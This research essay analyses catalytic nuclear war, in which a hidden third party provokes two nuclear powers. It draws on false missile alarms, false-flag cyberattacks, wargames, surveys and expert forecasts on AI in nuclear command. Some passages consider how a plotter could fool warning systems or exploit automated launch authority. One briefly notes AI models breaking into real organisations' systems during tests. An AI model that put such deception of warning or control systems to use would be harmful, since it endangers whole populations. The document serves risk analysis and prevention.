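Officers have exposed past false missile warnings quickly. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four cases in which American, Soviet or Russian warning systems raised a false alarm. Each probably lasted less than ten minutes, and in three of them the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. Route Fifty's *Hawaii and the Horror of Human Error* (2018) reports that when Hawaii's residents received a false missile alert in January 2018, military officials knew within minutes that no satellite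 or radar had detected a launch. But in these cases no one was trying to fake confirmation of the false alarm on a second sensor.

The American rules are looser for shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad. These arrive so quickly that commanders prefer a fast report to a certain one and accept more false alarms. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a report, but in a crisis or war the site's commander can reduce this to one, so a plotter who waits for a crisis may also face weaker safeguards. A unit that sends a false report must cancel it immediately, both by data message and over a voice conference, so the mistake should not last long. But Hayes points out that the regional and strategic systems share satellites and a control station, so a break-in there could affect both.

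### Weaker checks in Russia and China

Other nuclear powers may have fewer checks. Theodore Postol, a weapons scientist at MIT, believes that Russia lacks reliable dual phenomenology, according to Shipler (2022). He thinks Russian satellites cannot look straight down and pick out a missile's heat against the ground. If so, Russia would depend mainly on radar, which detects missiles later, and a plotter might have only one kind of sensor to deceive. Russia may have improved its satellites since this assessment in April 2022.

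In January 1995 a large weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway looked to Russian radar operators like the start of an American attack. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, said the launch had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association. Nobody meant to deceive Russia, but the incident suggests that an outsider could cause a false alarm without hacking by firing a real rocket from a suspicious place. Every working sensor would confirm the launch. The outsider would still need a rocket and a launch site, and a single missile looks little like a disarming attack.

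China has built large radars and infrared satellites, so it could require both to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom, two researchers at Berkeley, conclude in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that it probably does not. They find that Chinese military writers value fast reaction and look for technical fixes for false alarms. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missing a real attack. A system set to miss as few attacks as possible usually produces more false alarms, which would help someone trying to provoke a catalytic war.

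Some Chinese researchers want to use machine learning to fuse data from several sensors into a single assessment. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, and the system keeps working if one fails. But officers who see only the assessment may not know whether the radar and satellite data agreed or whether one outweighed the other. Richter and Tom suggest that separate algorithms for each kind of sensor would indicate that China had kept the independent check. They rely on published writing about a secret system and admit that nobody can judge it from outside with high confidence.

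### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe the 1983 alarm is the best-known case of a person overruling a warning system. The alarm came at a low point in US-Soviet relations, according to Chatham House. Petrov doubted it because it showed only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, Oko, was new and relatively untested, as Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov received a reprimand for breaking protocol.

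A plotter who knew Petrov's story would fake hundreds of missiles instead of five, but they would all have to appear on radar too. An officer might also have less reason to suspect software that had been right for ten years than Petrov had to suspect Oko.

### A fake threat and a false accusation

Outside the warning centres, false signals have lasted for days. On 20 December 2016, a website called AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Egypt Independent's *Duped by fake news story, Pakistani minister threatens nuclear war with Israel* describes what followed. Late on 23 December, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that "Pakistan is a Nuclear State too". Israel's defence ministry responded within a day that the reports were entirely false.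 On the night of 25 December, Asif wrote that Pakistan's weapons were only a deterrent and that it wanted to coexist in peace. He also deleted the threat, according to NTI.

The story was a poor forgery that named Moshe Ya'alon as defence minister, though he had left the post in May (The Times of Israel, *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*). A senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that Asif did not appear to have consulted anyone. Asif's staff could have exposed the story with a simple search, so the delay was in getting someone to check. But a tweet commits a government to very little, and Asif could not have ordered an attack without involving people who would have asked for evidence.

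Russia's "dirty bomb" allegations were more serious. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. On 23 October 2022, Russian state media reported that Ukraine was close to finishing one and would blame Russia for the blast. Russia's defence minister called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts that day. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim almost immediately, according to CSIS's *Six Days in October*. Russian officials kept repeating it, and on 26 October President Putin oversaw an annual exercise that simulated a massive nuclear strike. The warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October.

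Russia's foreign ministry supported its "dirty bomb" allegation with a photograph that it said showed a control room in a Ukrainian institute. DW's *Fact check* shows that a reverse image search traced the picture to a reactor near St Petersburg. There was never any evidence for the allegation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated*.

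Western governments knew the claim was false but not why Russia was making it. President Biden said on 25 October that he did not know whether a false flag was coming. CSIS lists five possible explanations: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a sincere belief, a message to the Russian public, and a distraction. It finds preparation and sincere belief better supported than the veiled threat, partly because American officials saw no unusual movements of Russia's nuclear forces.

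The United States responded almost entirely with public statements and private diplomacy, and encouraged India and China to speak against nuclear use. The allegation led the Russian and American military chiefs to talk for the first time since May, according to a report carried by SpaceWar.

This was not a catalytic plot, because Russia was fighting the war itself. But the victim of a catalytic plot could face the same uncertainty. If C discovered that a video of B's generals was forged, C might still suspect that B had made the video as a threat or a test.

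### Hackers who looked like someone else

Investigators usually need longer to identify a hacker than to reject a false story. In February 1998, the Pentagon discovered intruders in its unclassified networks while the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Gulf during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. The intruders in the case, which became known as Solar Sunrise, had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to the National Security Archive, the route and timing made officials ask whether Iraq was attacking.

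John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that after about a week officials believed the intruders were "probably hackers" but could not be sure (Kozaryn 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). According to an FBI memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the air force notified the FBI on 3 February, and agents searched the homes of two Californian teenagers on the 25th. Both confessed and named an Israeli accomplice.

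There is no sign that the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise wanted to frame Iraq, so it was not a false flag. The clues misled people by coincidence, which suggests that a deliberate false flag would not have to be elaborate if it came at the right moment. However, although the Pentagon set up a crisis team and put staff on 24-hour shifts, it did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions.

The cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea was a false flag. On 9 February, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the website and wireless network around the opening ceremony. The organisers restored their systems within hours, according to the International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Finding the culprit took longer because the attackers had planted clues that pointed to other countries, above all North Korea.

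The false clues in the Winter Olympics malware misled investigators for a while. Security companies blamed Russia, North Korea, Iran or China, according to CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution*. Some of the malware's filenames matched those from a bank robbery linked to North Korean hackers, but researchers had published the names in 2016, so anyone could have copied them. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported many leads but no firm culprit, and raised the possibility of a false flag. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky first suspected North Korea's Lazarus Group. They then found discrepancies showing that the apparent proof was an imitation, according to Kaspersky's *Olympic Destroyer*.

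Paganini's *Pyeongchang* (2018) notes that by 26 February, American officials had told The Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The U.S. Department of Justice announced formal charges in October 2020 in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

The attack resembled a catalytic plot in that an outside power targeted an event in South Korea and made it look like the work of a nuclear-armed neighbour. The usual explanation, though, is that Russia wanted revenge for the ban on its team. The attack damaged computers and killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how governments would behave after a deadlier one.

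| Case | Time to doubt or reject the signal | Time to name those responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Four false alarms in warning systems | Probably under 10 minutes each | No plotter |
| Fake Israeli threat, 2016 | Over three days after publication, but less than a day after the minister's reply | No public answer |
| "Dirty bomb" claim, 2022 | The same day | Known at once, but the purpose is still unclear |
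| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | About a week | About three weeks |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Within five days | 17 days or less through a leak, 32 months officially |

To avoid attacking the wrong country, C only has to doubt that B is responsible, not identify A. The middle column therefore matters most for preventing a catalytic war, and the last column matters most for deterring plotters, who may care whether anyone ever catches them. The official date for Olympic Destroyer also overstates the delay, because prosecutors need evidence they can use in court and a president doesn't need evidence of that kind.

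These times leave a comfortable margin if C can wait a week, but they are far too long if C's forces are already fighting B's and the hackers have disabled a warning radar.

### What AI adds to each side

The first argument that AI helps the defender is that it would give leaders more time to decide. In the earlier illustration, software that cut detection and assessment from eight minutes to three would leave a leader 20 minutes instead of 15 during a 30-minute missile flight, and two minutes instead of none during a 12-minute flight. Messmer thinks AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse sensor data more fully, and that the extra time could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Horowitz and colleagues also saw this benefit, and noted that automation had already made airliners and nuclear power stations safer.

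AI is also well suited to checking for forgeries. A forger has to get every detail right, while an investigator may need to find only one mistake. Suppose analysts check k independent features of a video, such as the shadows, the uniforms and the speakers' voices, and the forger gets each one right with probability r. The chance that the fake passes every check is:

rᵏ

If r, the forger's chance of getting each feature right, is 90 per cent and the analysts check 20 features, the fake passes about 12 per cent of the time. If AI raises r to 95 per cent, the fake passes 36 per cent of the time. If AI also lets the analysts check 40 features, that rate falls back to 13 per cent. The defender also has private information, such as an intercepted call showing that a general was somewhere else on the day of the supposed meeting, which a forger would have no way of knowing.

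Hacking investigations could benefit similarly. Kaspersky's researchers exposed the false North Korean fingerprint by comparing the code in detail, which software can do much faster than people. A government that could make this comparison within an hour might recognize a false flag before its leaders' first meeting ended.

However, more checks also flag more genuine videos as fake. If each check wrongly flags a genuine video 1 per cent of the time, at least one of 40 independent checks will flag about a third of genuine videos. C might then dismiss a true warning, or a real recording that B had released to prove its innocence. Analysts can require several flags before calling a video fake, but that makes it easier for a forgery to pass.

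Faster analysis also cannot supply missing evidence. Researchers at Cisco Talos concluded that, without traditional intelligence, the Olympic malware supported contradictory conclusions about who made it. An AI system trained to recognise Lazarus from its past code might have reached the wrong answer faster and with more confidence because of the planted fingerprint.

AI also helps attackers. Drollette fears that nobody will be able to check realistic fakes in time. The people behind Olympic Destroyer imitated another group by hand, and a language model could probably make such imitation easier. During tests in 2026, AI models entered real organisations' systems, which suggests that break-ins will also need less skill. Attackers can spend months preparing and choose when the defender has to respond.

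AI could also weaken the human check on missile warnings. Messmer notes that officers may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network whose reasoning they cannot follow. Even so, the defender's advantage looks strongest in missile warning, because the defender owns the sensors and has records of many real launches, while an outsider has to break in and falsify several sources at once. That advantage depends on keeping the sources separate, so systems that combine them into a single verdict are a concern. No one has yet shown whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in cases of forged videos and hacked networks.

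### Slowing the first clock

Governments can also give leaders longer to decide, which helps whether or not AI makes fakes harder to expose. The Carnegie Endowment's "decide under attack" proposal (2019) would let an American president order a delayed response. It is meant to reduce the present risks that the president fails to respond to a real attack or launches because of a false warning. Waiting would expose any forged missile attack, because American satellite sensors would show whether any warhead had exploded. But if the attack were real, the people and communication links needed to give the order would have to survive it.

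Delay would help less if an outsider set off a real bomb. Hayes thinks the explosion sensors could help with attribution, but a smuggled bomb leaves no missile track to trace. Hayes also proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with each other. B and C could then judge each other's alarms better, but a plotter who obtained the procedures would learn which checks to prepare for.

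## What human wargames and survey experiments show about leaders' choices

If nobody exposes a false signal in time, the outcome depends on what leaders do while they still believe it. Researchers study those choices with human wargames, which are simulated crises in which people make the decisions, and with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. In 2021, Johnson proposed using wargames to test his argument. The main studies of hacked command systems, unexplained attacks and autonomous weapons do not test it, because none has a hidden third party provoke two nuclear-armed sides. They do show how people behave at some of the steps required for a catalytic plot.

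### Weaknesses in nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest of these wargames, with 580 players in 115 teams. The players came from governments, armed forces, companies and universities. About 71 per cent were American, and 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising and takes over the region. In the second, it invades and considers being the first to use nuclear weapons.

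The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The second learned from intelligence reports that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
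|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, with an invasion under way, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the exploit. If the groups were about equal in size, that was roughly nine teams. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine would be in the half that had it would be about (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is less reliable, because it is a difference of about six teams to three.

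The players with only the NC3 weakness did not act early, although Johnson and Ford had both worried that a state that feared for its NC3 might act while it still could. In that group, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some said this was because they doubted their own weapons would work.

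The weakness created another danger because many teams responded to it by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to machines. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. Under such an order, an outsider who broke into the NC3 could set off a nuclear strike without faking signs of a missile attack, as long as the commanders blamed the neighbour.

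Players also had great confidence in the exploit, although its description carried the same warnings about uncertainty as the description of the weakness. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the share among teams that also had a weakness. Fear of a similar attack in return seems to have held back some of the teams with both. That fear no longer held them back in the second scenario, where 82 and 92 per cent of the two groups used the exploit. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included the exploit.

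If leaders behave like these players, a third party that wanted a war might do better to give C access to B's command system than to attack C's command system. This plot would work by making a state overconfident, whereas Johnson's scenarios work by frightening one.

The game did not test several parts of a plot. The players read that their NC3 had a weakness, but nobody attacked it or fed it a false warning. They also had no live opponent, so one side's mistake could not provoke the other. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit very powerful, and they accept that only a highly centralised system with few backups would be so easy to cut off. Schneider (2026) develops this point, arguing that centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entangled and complex ones make inadvertent or accidental escalation more likely.

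### An attack that nobody could explain

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise comes closest to simulating a provocation whose source is hidden. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with a total of 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council and advised the president.

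The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack that hits vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

Before they learned this, their advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war that required an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw that these responses were incompatible, since Washington could hardly mobilise against Beijing while asking for its close cooperation.

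The games' most important finding for a catalytic plot is that the same damage could lead to confrontation or cooperation between two nuclear powers, depending on who was blamed. The exercise does not show how convincing planted evidence against China would have to be, because nobody planted any.

Participants also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications and isolating infected data centres. These would let a president act at once without attacking anyone and leave more time to investigate. But participants thought uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. A plotter could exploit that by staging several attacks in a row.

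Smith and colleagues report the themes of the discussions but do not say how many participants favoured each position. The four sessions used nearly the same scenario, so we cannot tell from them what would have changed the participants' minds. Only the American side took part, so nobody played a Chinese government under suspicion.

### Autonomous weapons in a crisis

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the researcher Yuna Wong describes an earlier RAND wargame about whether crises escalate at machine speed when machines make the decisions. In the scenario, China is the dominant power in Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all sides have autonomous systems. The designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the fighting killed people, and Wong recalls that the first deaths changed the course of the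 game.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which players changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A fully autonomous weapon would help an outsider trying to start a war, who would only have to provoke the weapon rather than persuade a commander. RAND calls the work exploratory. The game concerned conventional war, and a single game cannot show whether crewed weapons would have led to less escalation.

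*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a later game about how people respond after an AI weapon kills by mistake. In it, 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts advised the American president during a confrontation between a carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Their briefings randomly described a new AI weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second half, the president used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The game then randomly had China try either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

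China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. With only 48 teams, the game could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy or training. After the accident, 94 per cent of the teams that had chosen aggressive actions in the first half did so again, and 65 per cent of those that had begun with de-escalatory actions took aggressive ones.

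B would face a version of this problem after an outsider hijacked its drone, since B's own weapon would have killed people by mistake. The players were sensitive to China's reaction, which suggests that a calm response from C might help keep B calm. But C makes the more dangerous decision in the hijacking plot, and C's counterpart in this game is China, which nobody played.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is closer to C's position. In early 2023, CSIS ran a crisis game with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led Green State, which was defending its ally Orange State against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly varied whether players knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. Purple's moves followed a script that ended with conventional strikes on Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites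 and bomber bases.

Knowing more about Purple's AI did not significantly change how players handled the early crisis or rated the risk of nuclear escalation. After the final strikes, players who knew less retaliated more forcefully but stayed below the nuclear threshold. They reasoned that a stronger conventional response would make up for what they did not know about Purple's systems.

CSIS treats the results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. The design cannot support that conclusion, because Purple had AI in both groups and nobody faced a rival without it. The sample was also too small to rule out large effects. For example, if 4 of 14 players in one group and 9 of 15 in the other had chosen the same option, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

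The last round is more informative about catalytic war. Green lost early-warning radars, as C does in the hijacking scenario, and the players responded with conventional weapons. The players knew who had attacked them, and a leader completely deceived by a plotter would feel equally sure, so the game is some evidence of how such a leader would act. It may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because Purple kept attacking and an innocent B would not.

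### Threats that a machine would carry out

Singer argued that no leader would let a machine decide on nuclear use. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested one reason a leader might do so, which is that it could make a nuclear threat more credible. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of the consequences would not stop a machine.

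In the experiment, British respondents imagined that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Everyone first read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the explicit threat, President Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the forbidden weapons. The MPs in the study read both versions, in random order.

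| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |

The second public sample read milder wording, which no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the explicit threat was automated, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

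The results suggest that leaders have a modest incentive to automate. If one did, a plotter in this scenario could trigger the system with just a false report of NATO aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that outsiders might hack such a system to start a nuclear war between their enemies, but their respondents did not have to consider a false alarm. The surveys also measure how the target of a threat responds, not whether the leader making it would actually give up control.

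The difference between the samples matters because many experiments survey only the public. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which the public and elites almost always responded in the same direction. Other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, so the public's responses are a less reliable guide to those of elites on these questions.

Their surveys also provide some evidence about automation bias. If people trusted machines too much, they should expect fewer accidents from an automated system. The first public sample instead rated an accidental Russian launch over 13 points more likely with automation, while the MPs' ratings did not differ significantly.

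People may be warier of a machine that fires weapons than of one that interprets evidence. The research that Dumbacher cites did find automation bias in national security tasks. The experts in the Taiwan game, by contrast, did not noticeably adjust their advice to what they knew about the weapon's accuracy, so telling officials how reliable a system is may not be enough to make them use it sensibly. Horowitz points out that overconfidence does little harm when a calculator is splitting a restaurant bill but could do a great deal when an algorithm is looking for missile launches. None of these wargames or surveys measured what officials would do if an AI system gave them a false warning of attack.

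### Language models in place of leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study from February 2026, language models nearly always turned to nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence about human leaders. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that such escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. The article's own simulations gave the models no specified goals and allowed them any move, but a few runs of three cases could not settle the question. The article also argues that wargames produce fundamentally human data, because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers.

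Lamparth and colleagues also had language models simulate teams in the same Taiwan game, which allowed a direct comparison with the human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated team members rarely disagreed with each other, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. Those models are old, and today's may play a role much better, but even a perfect imitation would not have a real country at stake.

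### An experiment with a hidden provocateur

A direct test of catalytic war would put two live teams, B and C, in a crisis and let the organisers secretly play the third party. Each person should play only once, and many of the games should contain no plotter, or players would learn to expect one. The organisers would assign games at random to different conditions:

- B carries out an attack on C, the hidden third party stages one that looks the same, or there is no attack.
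- The false evidence comes from AI, or from human forgers with the same time and budget.
- C's analysts have an AI tool that judges the evidence correctly, one that judges it wrongly, or no tool.
- The two teams have a hotline, or they do not.

Comparing attacks by B with staged ones would show whether C can tell them apart. Comparing AI forgers with human ones would measure what AI adds, which none of these games has done. At each turn, C's players would privately write down how likely they thought it was that the attack was real and that B was behind it. The organisers would then record whether C used force and whether either side used nuclear weapons. This would measure each step of a plot separately instead of only its final result.

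Size is the main practical obstacle. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions at the usual level of significance, the number of games needed in each is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of games in which the outcome occurs. Suppose AI forgeries doubled the share of games in which C used force, from 10 to 20 per cent. Detecting this would take about 200 games in each condition. With ten players per game, the two conditions would require nearly 4,000 people, almost seven times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited. Detecting a rise in nuclear use from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 2,300 games in each condition.

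Beliefs would be easier to study. If the share of teams that wrongly blamed B rose from 30 to 60 per cent, about 40 games in each condition would be enough to detect the change, or some 800 players in total. Organisers could halve that number by replacing B's players with a script, as CSIS did with Purple State. But a scripted B could not itself become suspicious of C, so this version could not test a double-sided attack.

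Funding for experimental wargames may be as hard to find as players. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments, funders and think tanks to invest in such games to study how AI influences people making hard decisions. It mentions a recent tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI in nuclear command, but notes that the exercise was not specifically an experiment.

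## Expert forecasts and written scenarios as evidence

Much of the argument over catalytic nuclear war relies on specialists' probability estimates and on written scenarios of how a war might start. Both are much cheaper to produce than a large wargame.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The largest survey of experts on nuclear risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. They defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years.

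| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The researchers first interviewed experienced specialists to find events that would change people's estimates. In spring 2024 the participants judged how likely each event was by 2030, and how the chance of catastrophe would change if it did or did not happen. That summer they answered a second survey, about policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys. Even so, a third of the participants gave at least one answer that the researchers discarded as inconsistent, such as that the risk would fall whether or not an event happened.

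AI came up mainly in a proposed policy under which the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would jointly assess the risks of AI in NC3 and suspend the most dangerous uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. These figures don't isolate the danger from AI inside NC3, because the policy also included talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Participants also considered whether better tracking technology would make missile submarines less reliable for a second strike. The median participant would not change their forecast if it did, which is surprising given how much concern there is in the literature about exposed nuclear forces.

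None of the questions concerned a third party that wants a war. The closest was about a terrorist attack in India that India blames on Pakistan-based terrorists, and the median forecast did not change for that either. But the question did not specify whether India was right or what the attackers wanted. A few participants raised the idea of such a third party themselves. One who thought a mistaken launch fairly likely wrote that armed groups had "elevated the chances of a false flag operation" that nuclear states could misinterpret.

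The survey's categories also fit catalytic war badly. It uses "inadvertent" in an unusual sense, for a detonation that occurs when a state wrongly believes it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. This definition would cover a leader deceived by a false missile warning, but not one who strikes first because of a forged video, since no attack seems to have begun. A strike prompted by the video would not be "deliberate" either, because the survey limits that term to attacks based on accurate information.

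The answers do show how much weight participants gave to mistaken launches. By Bayes' rule, the share of the catastrophe risk that involves a given event is:

share = P(event) × (risk if the event happens / overall risk)

The median expert gave an inadvertent detonation by 2030 a 1.3 per cent chance and thought it would triple the risk, so about 4 per cent of the risk comes from cases where one occurs. The figure for a deliberate detonation is also about 4 per cent, because the median expert gave it a 1 per cent chance and thought it would quadruple the risk. For the median superforecaster, the figures are about 0.3 per cent for inadvertent detonations and 3.4 per cent for deliberate ones. Multiplying medians is crude, but the superforecasters seem closer to the sceptics, who doubt that leaders would start a nuclear war by mistake.

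Other recent work leaves the same gap. A forecasting study presented at Harvard and described in the Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) also sets its threshold at 10 million deaths, which would exclude a plot that ended after one or two detonations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* covers AI directly but reports opinions, not probabilities of war. Of 42 specialists in nuclear and other unconventional weapons, 76 per cent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, which could be for better or worse. When asked for their top three risks, 62 per cent included wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure.

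### What small numbers can support

Forecasts of rare events depend heavily on the forecaster's method. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 specialists and forecasters considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would cross each of five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

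In one China scenario, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold, all-out nuclear war, differed by 20 orders of magnitude. One participant's figures implied a chance of about 1 in 11, while another's implied less than 1 in 800 quintillion.

Multiplication explains part of the gap:

10% at each of five steps: 0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

1% at each of five steps: 0.01⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

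There have been too few nuclear crises for anyone to learn whether a given step in escalation has a 10 per cent or a 1 per cent chance. But the Carnegie Endowment attributes the spread in estimates mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works, and it found no relationship between participants' fields of expertise and their estimates. The uncertainty was so large that the workshops could not establish whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China. A study with this much uncertainty also could not detect the effect of AI on a third party's chances of provoking a nuclear war.

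The way a forecaster divides up the possibilities also matters. Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter and Josh, point out that someone with no information, who might treat every outcome as equally likely, would get different probabilities from different lists of outcomes. If the outcomes of a nuclear strike in Ukraine are "contained" and "not contained", large-scale war gets 50 per cent. If the list splits "contained" into five kinds, large-scale war gets 17 per cent.

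The median expert gave a 95 per cent chance that there would be no catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 99 per cent. If none occurs, someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49, so that outcome would not settle which group was right. The superforecasters' record does not settle it either, because most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months.

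A forecast of whether a country will adopt AI can also reflect how likely the public is to find out. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported estimates by leading forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. They gave a 20 per cent chance that the United States would build a neural network into its NC3 by 2028 and that the public would know of it by 2038. They gave China 15 per cent, although they thought China more likely to do it. One forecaster's figures show why. That forecaster put American adoption at 60 per cent and disclosure at 35 per cent, for a combined chance of 21 per cent. The figures for China were 70 and 15 per cent, for a combined chance of 10.5 per cent.

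Small numbers are more useful for comparing steps. Participants in the Carnegie workshops largely agreed that stopping escalation high on the ladder would do most to prevent an all-out war, though that result is partly due to how the ladder was designed. Less predictably, their estimates implied that if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that it did so before 100 people had died. If so, an outsider might trigger a nuclear alert with a fairly small provocation, and measures that discourage early alerts deserve more attention than they get.

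### Johnson's case for fiction

Historians use counterfactuals to ask how the past might have gone if one thing had been different. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, applies the method to the future and makes the best case for treating invented crises as serious research.

The argument for written scenarios begins with a weakness in the historical record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a planner who extrapolates will expect deterrence to keep working. But some of that record may be due to luck, and hindsight makes whatever happened look inevitable. People asked in 1913 would have rated the chance of avoiding a world war very differently from people asked today. Institutions also settle on an "official future", a set of shared assumptions that their members rarely question. Most experts failed to foresee the Soviet collapse,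 despite visible signs such as falling productivity. A detailed scenario can make planners consider what they would do if one of their assumptions failed.

Johnson notes that people also overestimate new weapons. Many expected poison gas to transform war after its use in the First World War, but it proved less practical than explosives and fairly easy to defend against. A story in which a new technology falls short of expectations could therefore be as instructive as one in which it starts a war, but none of the article's three scenarios tells such a story.

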